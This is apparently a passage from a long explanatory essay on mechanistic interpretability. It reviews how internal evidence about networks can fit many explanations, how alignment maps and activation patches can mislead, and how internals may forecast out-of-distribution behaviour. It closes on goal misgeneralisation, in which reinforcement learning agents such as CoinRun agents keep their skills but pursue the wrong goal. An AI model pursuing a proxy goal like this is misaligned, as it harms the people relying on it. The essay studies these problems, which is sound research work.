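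These accounts may be more similar than they sound. A neuron that responds whenever a number leaves the same remainder on division by 10 follows a repeating pattern, so one researcher can call it a remainder heuristic and another a wave. Range neurons and remainder neurons could also be the parts of a two-path method. To test whether they form one algorithm, a researcher would have to state that algorithm in full and predict the effect of swapping its intermediate values. Dalton tried this with carries and failed, and knew of no earlier study that had found an internal representation of addition that changes the right digit and also updates the carry correctly.

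### Does an Othello model hold a board?

A similar dispute concerns transformers trained on lists of Othello moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that probes of a network's activations could identify which squares were empty and which held each player's pieces, although the network had never received a picture of the board. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probes read a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to suit it. This shows that the network uses the information, which probing alone cannot show.

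Nikankin and colleagues summarise the 2024 analysis *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* as finding that the network predicts legal moves using many separate heuristics.

Both findings can be true of the same network, because the 2022 result is about what the activations contain and the 2024 result is about how the network computes it. In Othello, a new piece flips the opponent's pieces that lie in a straight line between it and another piece of its own colour. A network could work out these flips with one general procedure that searches outwards from the new piece in all eight directions. It could instead use a separate local rule for each common arrangement on each part of the board, and a probe could still read the board from the rules' combined output.

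The board has only 64 squares, so enough local rules could cover every position. Nikankin and colleagues accept that heuristics would suffice to predict legal moves reliably. The all-inputs claim could then hold even though the network doesn't follow the general procedure. If some rules are missing, the network should make its errors on rare arrangements, and a tester could build games that contain those arrangements.

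The inductive bias probe of Vafa and colleagues tests how a network learns something new, not whether it represents the board. Their Othello networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike in this test. A network can represent the whole board and still do this, if training mostly strengthened the parts of that representation that determine the next move.

### What the methods cost and how far they reach

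Patching neurons one at a time takes many runs. Llama-3-8B has about 14,000 neurons per layer, so testing each one in 16 layers on 100 prompts would take over 22 million runs for one operation. Naganna and colleagues first estimated every neuron's effect from gradients, which is fast but approximate. They then patched only the top 2,000 neurons in each layer, which still requires 3.2 million runs.

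The human work is harder to reduce. Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis of a one-layer network took a lot of manual work, and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. Researchers also have to think of an algorithm before they can test for it with an interchange intervention. That was feasible for modular addition because the mathematics is old and well known, but few people could write a complete candidate algorithm for summarising a contract.

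In larger models, these methods have mostly found parts of mechanisms. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers could extract interpretable features from models with billions of weights. These features are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They also describe a gap between what models do and how well anyone understands how they do it, which they say may widen as models grow. They say it is unclear whether current internal methods can handle the failures that behavioural tests miss.

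Dalton knew of no study that had established that a reasoning model contains a conventional algorithm, even for addition. Dalton chose Olmo-3, which has 7 billion weights, because it was the only open model with both a reasoning version and a full record of the stages after pretraining. Developers of closed models can run the same experiments on their own systems, but outsiders can't check the results.

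## When internal evidence fits more than one explanation

An explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers apply. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. If several incompatible explanations pass, evidence from inside the network can't settle whether the model follows the same steps as the rule, just as a test score can't settle whether it matches the rule on all inputs.

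*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Suppose that in a translation model's training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron determines whether the model writes the Spanish masculine article "el". The neuron may respond to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the person's sex, which would just be grammar. Recording the neuron on in-distribution sentences can't separate these explanations, because the two properties always occur together. Ablating it shows that the model needs it to write "el", but not what activates it. To find that out, the experimenter needs a disagreement set, here sentences about female doctors or male nurses, on which the two explanations predict different activity.

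### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how many explanations can fit the same internal evidence. They trained networks to compute XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made them small enough to search exhaustively. An explanation had to name an algorithm built from logic gates such as AND and OR, and the neurons that carry it out.

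Researchers usually look for such explanations in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. In the circuit-first strategy, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for gates that matched the activity of each neuron in these circuits. In the algorithm-first strategy, they started from a formula for XOR, assigned its intermediate steps to neurons in every possible way, and kept the assignments that passed every interchange intervention.

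In one network, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They had 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit. Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas on this network for the algorithm-first strategy, and both passed, with a total of 159 assignments.

Another network of the same design shows where some of these numbers come from. The activity of one of its neurons falls as more of the inputs are 1. To read the neuron as a gate, one has to choose a cut and call everything above it 1, and two cuts work:

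| Inputs | Neuron's activity | Cut at −0.003 | Cut at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | between the cuts | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | | NAND (not both) | NOR (neither) |

The choice affects which gates fit the later neurons, so the number of interpretations multiplies from layer to layer. But part of this ambiguity comes from describing the neuron with only two values. With three, it could be described as counting the ones, and both gates would follow from that description.

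Some of the competing algorithms are also more alike than they look. Of 56 possible formulas for XOR, four passed in this second network. One computes "A or B" and "not both" and requires each to be true. Another uses the same neurons to compute "neither" and "both" and requires each to be false. These are the same test with the labels 0 and 1 swapped. The other two formulas form a similar pair, which computes XOR and then needlessly checks "A or B" again. Apart from the labels, the four formulas differ only in whether they include this extra step and which of two neurons they assign to "A or B".

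Even with such duplicates, the counts are too large to dismiss. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

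They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. This is weaker evidence about large models than the network's size suggests, because they had made those layers about as small as the XOR networks. Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, so we don't know how the count grows at that scale.

A tester can establish which function the small networks compute by checking all four possible XOR inputs. The explanations differ only about the steps the networks use to compute it.

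### Simpler, fuller or better-tested explanations

One response is to prefer the simplest explanation, for example the circuit with the fewest parts. This assumes that training builds networks without unnecessary parts, which nobody has established. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a quite different account. How simple an explanation is also depends on the language used to describe it, as it does for rules.

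A stricter test would require an explanation to account for the whole network, including the parts outside the circuit. Running a circuit alone shows that it can compute XOR, but not that the full network relies on it. If two neurons both hold the value of "A or B", an explanation that mentions only one would fail this test. The test would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits, but Méloux and colleagues suggest it as a direction for research and don't report how many would remain.

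Vilas and colleagues (2024) propose a framework that requires several complementary kinds of evidence. Barez and colleagues likewise propose evaluating claims about mechanisms along five dimensions. This approach assumes that a wrong explanation will fail at least one of the tests, which is plausible only if the tests have different weaknesses. It can rule out some explanations but may still leave more than one.

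### Looking at one part at a time

In larger networks, researchers often infer the algorithm from a single component, such as one attention head. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, tested this approach on strings with two types of bracket, where "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The textbook method for checking such strings uses a stack, a list whose most recent item comes off first. Each opening bracket goes onto the stack, and each closing bracket must match the one on top. An attention head that followed this method would put its weight on the most recent unclosed bracket.

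Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, to predict closing brackets. All reached at least 97% accuracy in-distribution, but most did not have the stack-like attention pattern. The researchers then took 40 training runs and summed the squared differences between pairs of runs' second-layer attention weights on the same string. The average difference was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

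Attention can even be uniform, with equal weight on every earlier position, and still support over 99% accuracy. This works if the contributions of each opening bracket and its matching closing bracket cancel out, leaving only the unmatched brackets to affect the average. Later calculations can then use that average to get the answer. The attention pattern alone suggests that the head ignores the string's structure, because the cancellation happens in the information the head averages.

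The trained models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Some of the differences between runs may therefore come from models learning different imperfect rules, rather than different ways of computing the right one. When the experimenters fixed the first layer so that it passed on only each bracket's type and depth, the average difference between runs fell to 0.24, so the differences also depend on the model's design.

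Wen and colleagues prove a similar result for weights. Deleting weights from a large enough random transformer in two different ways can almost certainly produce close copies of two smaller transformers that compute different functions, even when any one chosen weight matrix must be the same in both copies. The theorem covers networks made by deleting weights, not by ordinary training, but it shows that a single matrix may not be enough to tell what the whole network does. The remedy is to study the parts together, and Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict research that does so.

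### When the alignment map is too flexible

Interchange interventions do test parts together, but their results depend on where the experimenter looks for each variable. A variable such as a + b may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates. They then swap some of the coordinates and convert the result back. In distributed alignment search, they train the map so that swaps produce the outputs the candidate algorithm predicts.

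The maps are usually linear, which here means that they only rotate or reflect the activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the map, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
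2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. Suppose a network adds three numbers by computing b + c first, while the candidate algorithm computes a + b first. If the layer still contains all three numbers in some form, a powerful map can extract a and b and add them itself. After the swap, it can convert the result into activations that make the network produce the algorithm's output. The alignment is then perfect even though the map, rather than the network, computed a + b.

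The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. They used models with 31 to 410 million weights from Pythia, a family of open language models. The task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names.

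With an eight-layer non-linear map, interchange accuracy was nearly perfect for the largest model at every stage of training, even at the start, when its weights were random. The model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. So a high score can't show that a network follows an algorithm if the map is this flexible.

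One exception came from a separate task, which asked whether two pairs of inputs were of the same kind, either both with equal inputs or both with unequal inputs. An algorithm that copies the first input before computing the answer stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small, so the "any algorithm" claim holds for unlimited maps but not necessarily for maps that people can train.

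The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, but this only partly solves the problem. In the sentence task, linear maps' scores roughly followed the model's own progress and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But they were sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that linear maps too can learn part of the task. The restriction also assumes that networks store the relevant variables linearly, and researchers have found some that are stored nonlinearly. Even a stricter method doesn't make the explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues swapped the activations of whole neurons without any conversion and still found many perfect alignments.

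Another safeguard is to test the map on new inputs. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when those sentences used names absent from the map's training data. As with the models themselves, a held-out set from the same source was too easy a test. Experimenters can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network, which serves a similar purpose to control tasks for internal probes. If the map scores just as high on the untrained copy, its score is not evidence about what training produced.

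### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Even a simple linear patch can change the output by a route the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A network with three hidden units copies its input x to its output. The units' values are x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

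Now patch from x = 5 into x = 1. The ordinary way is to replace the third unit. The alternative is to replace the sum of the first two units, which is 5 in the source, while keeping the difference between them, which is 1 in the base:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with unit 3 replaced | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
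| Base with the sum of units 1 and 2 replaced | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches produce 5. The second does so by turning on the dormant unit, using information from a unit that never affects the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on the sentence task with two names. They used alignment search to find a direction (one coordinate) in the neurons of layer 8 that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching all the neurons in the layer did not reduce it at all, which is hard to explain if the layer normally carries this information. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, kept most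 of its effect after the same removal, falling from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means that the model now tends to prefer the wrong name.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They point out that the patch in layer 8 changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, because several components may each contribute to the answer.

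Wu and colleagues also apply the check to the toy network. They calculate that patching the third unit, the supposedly genuine route, gives only 1.8 instead of 5 once the ignored part is removed. This calculation leaves the remaining part at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to full length, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output is 5 for both routes. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it removes the loss. With or without rescaling, the check doesn't single out the dormant route in the toy network, so the GPT-2 results are better evidence for its value.

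Both sides agree that the toy network has more than one valid description. Rotating the coordinates of its hidden layer swaps the roles of the two routes. Wu and colleagues compare this to computing x as x − x + x, where either the first or the last x could be the one that supplies the result while the other two terms cancel. Makelov and colleagues argue that GPT-2 is different, because the rotation would have to mix separate components of the model.

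Méloux and colleagues suggest that the dispute is about what an explanation is for. On a pragmatic view, any explanation is acceptable if it lets people predict and control the model. This assumes that they have specified which predictions and changes they need, and have tested them. The pragmatic view gives up the requirement that an explanation be unique, which sometimes does no harm. For example, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

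But control is not enough to support the same-steps claim. Makelov and colleagues show that a common way of editing facts in a language model, making a small change to one weight matrix, can work by activating a dormant pathway. This would explain an earlier finding that such edits succeed even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. An engineer who only wants the model to give a new answer can still use the edit, but its success doesn't show where or how the model produced the old one.

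## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs from the network's internals

When several explanations of a network pass the same tests, researchers can compare what each one predicts for untried inputs. Lee and colleagues argue that any explanation of a network's internals should be predictive in this way, as well as falsifiable (some experiment could show it to be wrong) and reproducible across runs and inputs. In their translation example, a researcher who had never seen a sentence about a female doctor could notice that the network represents professions and sexes in overlapping ways, predict that it would make mistakes on such sentences, and test the prediction by writing some.

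They rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three requirements. Attention patterns get the lowest rating, failing all three. The rating for prediction looks too harsh, because Li and colleagues used attention patterns to forecast which rule a network would follow. They inspected each network on ID strings only, then compared the forecast with the network's answers on a disagreement set. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), a short early version of that work, had already reported that such observations can predict OOD behaviour.

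### 270 networks and three groups

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the filtered parenthesis strings, each of which satisfies both Equal-count (as many openings as closings) and Nested (properly nested) or neither. They varied the numbers of layers and attention heads, the two seeds, and the weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero during training. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings.

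Each network then classified 1,000 strings that pass Equal-count and fail Nested. A network that follows Nested rejects every string and scores 100%, while one that follows Equal-count accepts every string and scores 0%. The researchers grouped the networks by their outputs and found one group near 0%, another with high scores, and a third of 18 networks at about 55%. Those 18 had nearly identical outputs, accepting strings that began with an opening mark, as First-symbol does. First-symbol scores 55% because about 55% of these strings begin with a closing mark and are correctly rejected.

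The number of layers and the weight decay had the largest effects:

| Layers | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 30 First-symbol, the rest Equal-count | all 60 Equal-count |
| 2 | mostly closer to Nested | closer to Nested, more reliably |
| 3 | very mixed | mixed, with more Equal-count |

Weight decay favoured Equal-count at one depth and Nested at another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one of the rules is simpler for transformers. The number of heads made no significant difference, but the seeds did. In the most extreme cases, changing only the starting weights or only the data order moved the score by more than 90 points.

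Many networks scored between the extremes, although Li and colleagues see the groups as support for the view that a network either follows a rule or doesn't. Sixty-six networks scored exactly 0%, but only 28 reached 90% and only three reached 100%. By the end of training, 53% of the networks had settled below 20% or above 80%. Here, "follows Nested" therefore means agreeing with Nested much more often than not.

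### A leftover heuristic

First-symbol gets only about 75% of ID strings right, so the 18 networks can't have been using it alone. Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic comes from a vestigial circuit, one that was useful early in training but is no longer needed, and that the networks learned to suppress it on ID strings but not on others. This fits the finding that many one-layer networks that ended up with Equal-count passed through a stage where their OOD scores matched First-symbol. It also fits the finding that the heuristic survived only in networks trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts.

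The behaviour doesn't require any suppression, though. A network that always followed the rule "yes if the counts are equal and the first mark is an opening one" would give the same answers as one that switched between two rules. It would make no ID errors, because every ID string with equal counts is nested and therefore begins with an opening mark. In the disagreement set the counts are always equal, so its answers would depend only on the first mark. The vestigial account could still explain where the check on the first mark came from, since the check helps a network that can't yet count and is redundant in one that can.

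### Attention that tracks nesting

To make a forecast, Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention reflects information needed to apply Nested but not Equal-count. They call a position a violation if the string up to that point has more closing marks than opening ones. A head tracks violations on a string if the weights it gives to violations are all higher, or all lower, than the weights it gives to other positions.

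Here is an invented example with the string "())(((", which fails both rules, like half of the training strings. The weights are those each head assigns just before the network answers.

| | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ( | Tracks violations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openings minus closings so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| Head A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | yes, more weight on the violation |
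| Head B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | yes, less weight on the violation |
| Head C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | no |

A head counts as hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions. Most hierarchical heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always put more weight on violations. Sign-matching heads put more weight on violations only when the string has more closings than openings overall, and otherwise put more weight on the other positions. Among the networks with hierarchical heads on ID data, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

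The forecast is that a network with at least one hierarchical head will favour Nested. No one-layer network had such a head, and none learned Nested. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head favoured Nested, but only 68% of the networks that favoured Nested had one. The remaining 32% may use nearly uniform attention, which Wen and colleagues had shown is enough to check brackets.

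Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on networks that weren't used to fit them. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen network from the Nested group gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Basis of the forecast | New networks, familiar training settings | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
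| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

So someone who has tested networks trained in the same way can forecast better from the settings than from the internals. The internals become more useful when the settings are new. The five statistics, such as the largest attention weight, did slightly better than the hierarchical heads without using the definition of a violation. Good forecasts here therefore don't require understanding the heads.

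### The same method on English questions

A second set of 79 transformers learned to turn statements into questions. Their training questions fit both Move-first and Move-main. The networks shared one design and differed essentially only in their seeds, so their settings could not predict their behaviour. Li and colleagues looked in the first three layers for an attention head that, on at least 80% of ID sentences, puts more than 0.2 of its weight on the main clause's auxiliary just before the question begins.

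Of the 79 networks, 59 had the head. Of those 59, 76% favoured Move-main, and 85% of all the networks that favoured Move-main had the head. That works out to about 45 of the 59 networks with the head, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. Forecasting Move-main for every network would have been right about 67% of the time, so checking for the head improves the forecast only moderately.

It is also unclear what the head detects. In the ID questions, the main auxiliary is always the first auxiliary, so a head that detects the first auxiliary would also meet the definition. Lee and colleagues' neuron for male doctors has the same problem. The forecast can work without resolving this, because it relies only on the association found across networks.

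### Heads that forecast a rule and work against it

Li and colleagues then tested whether the hierarchical heads cause the behaviour that their presence predicts. They replaced every attention pattern in the parenthesis networks with equal weights on all earlier positions and retested them. After this ablation, networks with violation-detecting heads agreed with Nested less often, as one would expect if the heads help to apply the rule, but networks with sign-matching heads agreed with it more often. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing its pattern with an average one, gave the same result.

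A possible reason is that the strings in the disagreement set all end with equal counts. On such strings, a sign-matching head puts its weight on the positions that are not violations, so it draws less information from the positions that show the string isn't nested. Li and colleagues conjecture that these heads either malfunction on OOD data or are side effects of learning Nested. They reject the idea that the heads are vestigial, because weight decay made them more common.

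The result came from classifying the heads by their attention on OOD strings. When the researchers classified them on ID strings, as a forecaster would have to, ablation tended to *lower* agreement with Nested for both types. Part of the difference probably comes from the 25% of ID sign-matching heads that consistently favoured violations on OOD strings. In the question-formation networks, ablation changed the OOD score by less than one percentage point on average, and not reliably in either direction. Li and colleagues therefore call the reversal "a proof of existence" and not a general result.

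Flattening all the attention in the parenthesis networks reduced ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average, but it often changed OOD accuracy a great deal. The correlation between the two effects across networks was just 0.24. This may be partly because ID accuracy moved so little, since small changes near 100% are hard to rank. Even so, someone who tried to validate a mechanism by running this ablation only on ID strings would have concluded that attention patterns hardly matter, which is wrong for the disagreement set.

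Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate for the ablation on in-distribution (ID) data but fail elsewhere. If so, an ablation that does no harm on ID data is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the component. The opposite error is also possible. Lee and colleagues cite a feature associated with refusing requests that was found on chat data but did not carry over to ordinary web text. An intervention therefore supports a claim about the inputs the experimenter tested, and extending that claim to other inputs requires further tests.

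### Predicting whether a single answer is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether each of a model's answers was correct, working mainly with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The best predictors were internal states that the model uses to produce the answer.

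One of their five tasks is a version of the two-name sentence task that Sutter and colleagues used. For "Carla and David were working at the school. Carla decided to give a key to", the answer is David, the name that occurs only once, and the intermediate variable records that it is the second name. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, goes like this:

1. Collect ID prompts that the model answers correctly, and use alignment search to find the part of the activations that holds the variable.
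2. Carry out interchange interventions on that part, with a new prompt as the source and several of the collected prompts as bases.
3. Count how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Suppose the answer to the new prompt is the first name in it. Inserting the state from that prompt into the run about Carla and David should change the output from "David" to "Carla". If the output changes as expected on nearly all the collected prompts, the model has probably computed the variable correctly, and the method predicts a correct answer. If the insertion mostly fails, the method predicts an error.

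Value probing takes less compute because it needs no swaps. A probe is trained on ID prompts to read the variable's value from the same place in the network. On a new prompt, the probability the probe gives to its most likely value is used to predict whether the model will answer correctly. A probability of 98% for "first" suggests a clear internal state and a correct answer, while 55% suggests a state between the two values.

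Huang and colleagues made OOD prompts by changing details that should not affect the solution, choosing changes that lowered the model's accuracy. Because they had no access to Llama's training data, they could not tell whether these prompts were OOD relative to it, so they defined the term relative to the task. The table compares their two methods with the model's own confidence (the best of four versions) and with a probe, applied at the end of the prompt, that was trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The scores are again AUROCs, this time for ranking right answers above wrong ones.

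| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe for correctness | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Which name occurs once? Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | over 0.99 |
| Which country is a city in? New template language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
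| Multiple-choice exam questions, with a distracting extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Pretend not to know Harry Potter, reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten out-of-distribution settings. One exception was longer Harry Potter passages, where confidence scored 0.93 and simulation 0.86. On in-distribution prompts, simulation's advantage was smaller and disappeared on some tasks.

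In a variation on the city task, the prompt begins with two worked examples about cities in the same country, which can mislead the model into repeating that country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy hardly fell, and confidence and simulation both scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, its accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, and confidence scored at best 0.74, while simulation still scored 0.93.

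These comparisons don't isolate the value of causal features, because counterfactual simulation also uses knowledge of the task's algorithm. A fairer test keeps the method fixed and changes only where it reads from. A probe for correctness averaged 0.78 across the ten OOD settings when it read the causal variables and 0.68 when it read other parts of the activations, and it did better with the causal variables in seven of the ten. This is reasonable evidence for the claim, though less striking than the headline results.

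### How far the two studies conflict

Li and colleagues compare many networks and ask which rule each one follows. A feature can help answer that without contributing to a network's answers, provided it tends to develop in the same networks as the rule. They compare this to the genetic link between red hair and tolerance of painkillers. Such a feature can't help with Huang and colleagues' task, where the network stays the same and the prediction has to change between prompts. For example, a hierarchical head is present whether the current answer is right or wrong. Predicting which answers are wrong requires something that also goes wrong in those cases, and the natural place to look is an internal state the network uses to compute the answer.

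Most of the results are therefore compatible. In both the parenthesis study and Huang and colleagues' study, a feature's effect on the output wasn't enough to make it a good predictor of OOD behaviour. The parenthesis study doesn't show that causal features predict badly, though, because violation-detecting heads both support Nested and predict it. Huang and colleagues found early-layer states that strongly affected the output but predicted OOD correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them properly even when it goes on to make a mistake.

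Huang and colleagues make a broader claim, that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. The auxiliary-detecting heads in the question-formation networks are evidence against this, because they carry some information about OOD behaviour even though ablating them changes almost nothing. But they predicted that behaviour only moderately well, so one could argue that they aren't reliable signals.

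### What a forecast needs in advance

Li and colleagues tested 180 networks on the disagreement set and found that hierarchical heads go with Nested 96% of the time, which nobody could have known from first principles. A similar forecast for a new kind of model requires a population of comparable models whose OOD rules are already known. Developers of large language models don't train hundreds of copies, and on most real tasks nobody can list the rules the copies might follow. Li and colleagues add that individual heads matter less in larger models, which would make such patterns harder to find.

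Another, simpler objection is that a tester who can build a disagreement set can run the new model on it and see which rule it follows. For a single model, this takes less work than calibrating a forecast and gives a more certain answer. Forecasts are worth making when the tester doesn't have the relevant inputs.

Research on image models suggests that the calibration can sometimes come from smaller or different models. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained medium-sized networks with nearly identical in-distribution accuracy and looked for in-distribution measurements that predicted how well the networks' features would work on new object classes. Networks did worse on new classes if the activations for each familiar class varied in fewer independent directions that matter for classification. They then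 applied this finding to 20 public network designs, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always had higher in-distribution accuracy, but where the older ones scored better on the geometric measures, they also did better on new classes. This test retrains the final layer for the new classes, so it measures how reusable the features are, not which rule the original network followed.

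Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compare circuits instead. They extract a circuit for each class of object in each of several picture styles. Their score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in two styles, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. Across 48 image models, the score's rank correlation with OOD accuracy was 0.88, against 0.58 for a standard comparison of activations. They also prove that ranking models by this score becomes correct as the number of sampled styles grows, but the proof assumes that models with higher OOD accuracy have higher scores, which is what a user would want to know. The evidence for that assumption is the correlation across the 48 models, so this evidence again depends on a population of tested models. *Inside-Out* also proposes circuit-based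 measures for vision transformers, for choosing a model and for monitoring it after deployment.

Huang and colleagues' method requires an algorithm for the task that researchers have already found in the model, but it doesn't require a population of models because it calibrates on one model's own correct answers. They had such an algorithm for the name and price tasks, but a short program could check those answers directly. For the exam questions, which range from abstract algebra to international law, they knew only how models pick out the letter of an option. On in-distribution exam questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.79 and the model's own confidence scored 0.81.

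## When what the model has learned is a goal

In reinforcement learning, a model, called an agent, takes a series of actions instead of giving a single answer. It receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. An agent that always earned its reward in training may be pursuing the intended goal or something else that was always present with it, and its training rewards would be the same in both cases.

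### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and monsters, and collects a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents cope with new levels. The coin is at the far right of every level in that paper, so an agent that has learned to get the coin and one that has learned to go right earn the same reward, however many new levels the tester tries.

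In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Measuring how often the agent gets the coin partly hides this failure, because the coin often lies on the agent's path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. The 3.6-point difference doesn't show that the agent aimed for the coin, since the agent was also better at staying alive. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind the agent. But the coin may still have had some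 influence. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, and their agents missed the real one less often.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Judging by the 59% figure, an agent that ran past the coin would still collect it in more than half of those levels, so it would lose less than 1% of the total reward. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But the amount of variation needed differs between games. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the upper right corner, agents kept relying on the location until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area.

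If levels where the goals conflict are rare, they have little effect on average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore studies training that minimises the worst-case regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best it could have got. It proves that an agent can come close to the highest average reward and still have the wrong goal, but that this can't happen under the regret objective. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels, although they did not always find the policy the theory describes. The approach also needs a level generator that can produce levels where the goals conflict.

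Armstrong and colleagues tried asking a person instead. Their algorithm compared unlabelled images from the new levels with training images and produced two possible rewards, one for each goal. A person can choose between them by looking at two pictures. After more training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, and the result is for one game.

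### A wrong goal or a lost skill

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for an agent that keeps its skills on new levels but pursues the wrong goal, such as one that efficiently reaches the wrong place. An agent that falls into lava on those levels has lost a skill instead. Both earn low reward, so a tester has to look at what the agent did to tell them apart. The difference matters for safety because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do much more damage than an incompetent one.

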